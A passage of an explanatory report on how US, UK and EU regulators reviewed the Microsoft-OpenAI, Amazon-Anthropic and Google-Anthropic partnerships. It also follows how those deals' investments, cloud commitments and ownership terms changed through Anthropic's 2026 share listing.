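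Commissioner Melissa Holyoak shared Ferguson's concerns in her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), but she valued the report's detail about a handful of important deals. She had opposed publishing an earlier 6(b) report on companies that manage prescription-drug benefits, but wrote that this one "leaves no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict consumers' free speech, which the study had not covered.

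### The UK and EU reviews

European regulators reviewed the partnerships under merger law, which first requires them to decide whether a deal counts as a merger. In all four of their rulings, they went no further than that question.

| Partnership | Authority and date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-OpenAI | European Commission, announced June 2024 | Microsoft had not acquired lasting control |
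| Amazon-Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | The deal did not meet the UK size tests |
| Google-Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft-OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence but not control |

UK law lets the CMA review deals that give one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, or that raise existing influence to control, as well as changes of ownership. When the CMA decided the two Anthropic cases, it could review a deal only if the target also had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK.

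Amazon's deal did not meet these size tests. According to Competition Intelligence (2024), a blog on competition law, the CMA thought Amazon's consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence but did not need to decide whether they had. Google's deal did not pass the earlier step, because the CMA found that Google could not materially influence Anthropic.

Microsoft's case was a closer call. The company acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The CMA had not thought the deal worth investigating at the time, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to act on the original investment, and it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control of OpenAI.

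The obvious test of Microsoft's influence came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, from a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, argued that the episode and other developments "strongly suggest" Microsoft had decisive influence. After reading the internal documents, the CMA called Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of these events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and although Altman might not have returned without its support, OpenAI's staff and executives also put pressure on the board.

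OpenAI's account changed during the CMA's 15-month inquiry. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. In September 2024 it described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, and gave examples of their use. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, particularly after the changes to their compute agreement in January 2025. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that important parts of the partnership changed during the inquiry.

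FTC staff worried mainly that rival developers might lose access to compute, while the CMA worried more that Microsoft's rivals in cloud services and office software might lose access to OpenAI's models. The CMA never ruled on whether this had happened or was likely, and wrote that its decision was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise".

Some headlines suggested otherwise, including Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) and ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. The CMA did fully clear a related deal, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team. It decided that the hiring counted as a merger but found no competition concern because Inflection had only a limited presence in the UK, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024).

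In the EU, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI would have counted as a merger only if it had brought a lasting change of control. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that a thorough review had found no such change, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The Commission still sent further questions about whether the exclusivity clauses could harm competitors, this time under the rules against abuse of a dominant position, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Under those rules, an exclusive contract can be illegal even if neither company controls the other.

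## The partnerships and the regulators after the report, 2025 to 2026

In the two years after the staff report, OpenAI and Anthropic both began buying compute from more suppliers and promised their original partners far more money than before. Much of the evidence on Anthropic comes from the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has made no such filing, so information about its terms comes from announcements and press reports.

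### Microsoft gives up exclusivity

In January 2025 Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on OpenAI's future orders, but it gave up that right late in the year, when the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In the same restructuring, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

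OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would remain its primary cloud partner and would get its products first, but that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) pointed out that this allowed OpenAI's models to run on Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft kept a 27 percent stake in OpenAI and a non-exclusive licence to its technology until 2032, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

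Under the amendment, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before, until 2030 and up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence.

Microsoft's right to get products first is much weaker than exclusivity, but it resembles the parity clauses that FTC staff described. If OpenAI finishes a product before Azure is ready for it, customers of other clouds may have to wait. According to Index.vn, the right doesn't apply if Microsoft cannot support the product or chooses not to, so Microsoft can't hold a product back indefinitely by refusing to host it.

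Amazon gained the most from the change. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers, which fits the CMA's earlier finding that OpenAI had lost sales because of exclusivity. Some exclusivity remained, as Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute a new OpenAI platform for businesses.

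### Anthropic's investors put in more money

Amazon put another $5 billion into Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic in turn committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, Fortune (2026) reported. The minimum is $110 billion through April 2036, according to the prospectus. That averages $11 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion a year under the commitment Anthropic reportedly made in 2023.

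Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. It could invest another $30 billion, tied to revenue targets, for a total of up to $40 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, according to its final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

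The staff report left open how far the investments depended on the cloud contracts. Amazon's 2026 deal with Anthropic links the two by contract. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the later money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets compute-capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Google's further funding depends partly on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties.

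Anthropic also bought compute from companies outside the two original partnerships. Microsoft became both an investor and a supplier, with a minimum purchase of $44.9 billion through May 2033. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that also develops AI models, up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity into 2029. SpaceX's prospectus had listed the contract at $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, but the contract soon grew to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity.

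### Circular spending at the new scale

By the time of the share listing, Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $231.3 billion on their cloud services. In 2024 the two sums were roughly equal. Investment money can therefore cover only a small part of the commitments, and customers will have to pay for most of the rest.

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent 55 percent of its revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion for the half-year. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On those figures, little of the investors' money had gone back to them yet.

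Profit from the cloud contracts could still pay for the stakes. On the earlier assumption that a provider spends 60 cents to deliver a dollar of cloud services, Amazon would make $44 billion on a $110 billion commitment, more than the $33 billion it will have invested if Anthropic draws everything on offer. This profit counts as a saving only if Amazon had no other buyer for the capacity.

The clearest example of circular finance now involves a chip company, a kind of supplier the FTC study left out. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent as Anthropic debt, which carries 9 percent interest in normal conditions. Anthropic never receives this money as cash, so it can't spend it elsewhere.

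### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later versions of the filing disclose, with the companies named, some of the kinds of terms that FTC staff had to redact.

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, and Google owned 13.4 percent, worth about $147 billion. Amazon still holds notes from its 2023 and 2024 investments, which convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. A 12 percent ownership cap limits conversion unless Amazon waives it, though press accounts do not explain how the 14.6 percent stake fits under the cap.

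Amazon and Google both hold Class N stock in Anthropic, which has no vote except where the law requires one and generally becomes voting stock only when an unrelated buyer acquires it. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements are good evidence that Amazon and Google don't control Anthropic through their shares. They are weaker evidence that the two companies lack influence, because Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI with few formal rights. The US merger notice rules also depend largely on voting rights, so stakes worth more than $100 billion each may still fall outside them.

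According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the filing also shows that the providers' marketplaces accounted for 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025, about $351 million in all, an estimate that 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* attributes to Reuters. These marketplace fees do not show whether the providers also take a share of sales through Anthropic's own API, as press reports cited by FTC staff had suggested.

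The table compares the terms known around the time of the staff report with the latest ones disclosed.

| Term | Around January 2025 | Latest disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft-OpenAI** | | |
| Microsoft's interest | Capped share of profits | 27 percent stake |
| Cloud commitment | "Billions" | $250 billion |
| Hosting | Exclusive, then right of first refusal on new capacity | Any cloud, but products appear first on Azure |
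| Revenue sharing | In both directions | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap |
| Technology licence | Exclusive, with exceptions | Non-exclusive until 2032 |
| **Amazon-Anthropic** | | |
| Investment | $8 billion | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more available |
| Amazon's interest | Convertible notes and non-voting shares | 14.6 percent, non-voting, plus notes |
| Cloud commitment | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
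| **Google-Anthropic** | | |
| Investment | $2.55 billion | About $33 billion |
| Google's interest | Non-voting shares and notes | 13.4 percent, non-voting |
| Cloud commitment | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Some important terms remain secret. Anthropic blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's. The exhibits that Rijo lists include financing agreements and a chip lease, but no cloud-service or marketplace contracts, which are the documents most likely to contain parity clauses or rules on what a provider may do with a developer's data.

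Securities filings are also an uneven substitute for a 6(b) order, because each company discloses what matters to its own shareholders. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, for example, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai.

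### Did other developers get compute?

FTC staff worried that a provider might deny compute to its partner's rivals. In the largest deals since then, providers have instead sold compute to rivals. Amazon, a major owner of Anthropic, agreed to sell $138 billion of cloud services to OpenAI. Microsoft sells compute to Anthropic despite its stake in OpenAI, and Google also sells compute to Anthropic, although Claude competes with Google's Gemini models.

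One reason may be that the providers no longer back only one developer each. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested, or agreed to invest, in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon refused to serve OpenAI to help Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and damage another of its investments. But common ownership creates a different problem, because an investor in both companies gains less from fierce competition between them than an investor in only one.

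In the prospectus, Anthropic still warns shareholders of the original risk, that cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". The warning does not mean this has happened, and companies have legal reasons to list many possible risks.

How smaller developers fared is much less clear. AIStockWire tracks $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI compute and attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic, together about 89 percent of the total. Microsoft and Meta are next, with $70.9 billion and $65.2 billion. That leaves about $32 billion, or 2 percent, for everyone else.

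The tracker's gaps weaken what looks like strong support for the staff's suggestion that the partnerships' own needs could crowd out other customers. It counts some contracts at the maximum they could reach, and it can't count small, unannounced purchases or the data centres that companies such as Google build for themselves. It would miss both a start-up that rents $5 million of chips without trouble and one that a provider turned away.

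### Are the developers more locked in?

OpenAI and Anthropic now have alternatives that they lacked, or barely had, when FTC staff were writing the report, so both can bargain over each new order. Claude is available on all three of the largest clouds, and Anthropic has arranged to use Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, according to a funding announcement published by GIC, an Anthropic investor. OpenAI's contract with Oracle for the Stargate data centres is worth about $300 billion, more than its commitment to Microsoft, so rival clouds were not shut out of its business.

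According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity whether or not it uses it, though only as they deliver it. Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, with an exception for some undelivered capacity at Microsoft. Under the Google and Amazon agreements, it must generally pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

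Suppose Anthropic has promised to spend $10 billion with a provider in a year, and a new cloud offers the same capacity for $7 billion. If Anthropic moved, it would still owe the first provider $10 billion and would pay $17 billion in total. But if it needed twice as much capacity, it could buy the second half from the cheaper cloud and save $3 billion. The commitments therefore leave a fast-growing developer fairly free to choose suppliers for its new needs. They would restrict Anthropic much more if its growth stalled, which is also when it would have the least money to pay.

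Some contracts are more flexible. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. But if SpaceXAI cancels, Anthropic could lose a large amount of compute in three months.

Amazon also has financial leverage over Anthropic that has little to do with moving software. It collects money from customers who buy Claude through its marketplace, and it holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes. When the notes fall due, Amazon may choose to recover them from sums it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Being a creditor and a sales channel gives Amazon more ways to pressure Anthropic than it would have if it only rented out chips, even if Anthropic can get chips elsewhere.

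### Was sensitive information misused?

There is no public evidence that a cloud provider used a partner's confidential information to build a competing product. But outsiders would find such misuse hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Cloud providers' opportunity to see their AI partners' business information has probably grown with the volume of business. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the marketplace arrangements give providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", and that the providers may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing efforts. Microsoft and OpenAI plan to keep working together on chips and data centres, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

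A minority stake in a developer does not remove a partner's temptation to misuse the developer's information. Google keeps all the profit from Gemini but has a claim on only about 13 percent of Anthropic's. If it used what it knew about Anthropic to move $100 million of profit from Claude to Gemini, it would be about $87 million better off, before any loss of Anthropic's cloud business. The risk of that loss gives Google a real reason not to misuse the information, since Anthropic is among its largest customers and has other suppliers. Buying from several cloud providers may therefore protect a developer's information as well as its bargaining power.

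### US enforcement since the report

No known FTC complaint, order or settlement cites the staff report. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the report's "areas to watch", became the agency's chair three days after the report came out. He shared the worry about large technology companies controlling AI developers, so his appointment did not rule out a case.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers, and confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The legal question is whether the companies treated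 consumers unfairly or deceptively, so the answer would not decide whether Amazon's stake or Microsoft's contract harms competition.

The Department of Justice posed the most direct threat to one of the partnerships. After winning its case over Google's monopoly in internet search, the department proposed in November 2024 that the court make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would leave the most advanced AI to the largest technology companies. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, and Google has since invested about $30 billion more in Anthropic.

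When Anthropic listed its shares, Lina Khan, who had opened the FTC study, told Axios that the providers' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its three cloud partners as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and says the resulting conflicts are difficult to anticipate or mitigate fully. No US agency has publicly ruled on whether these conflicts have reduced competition.
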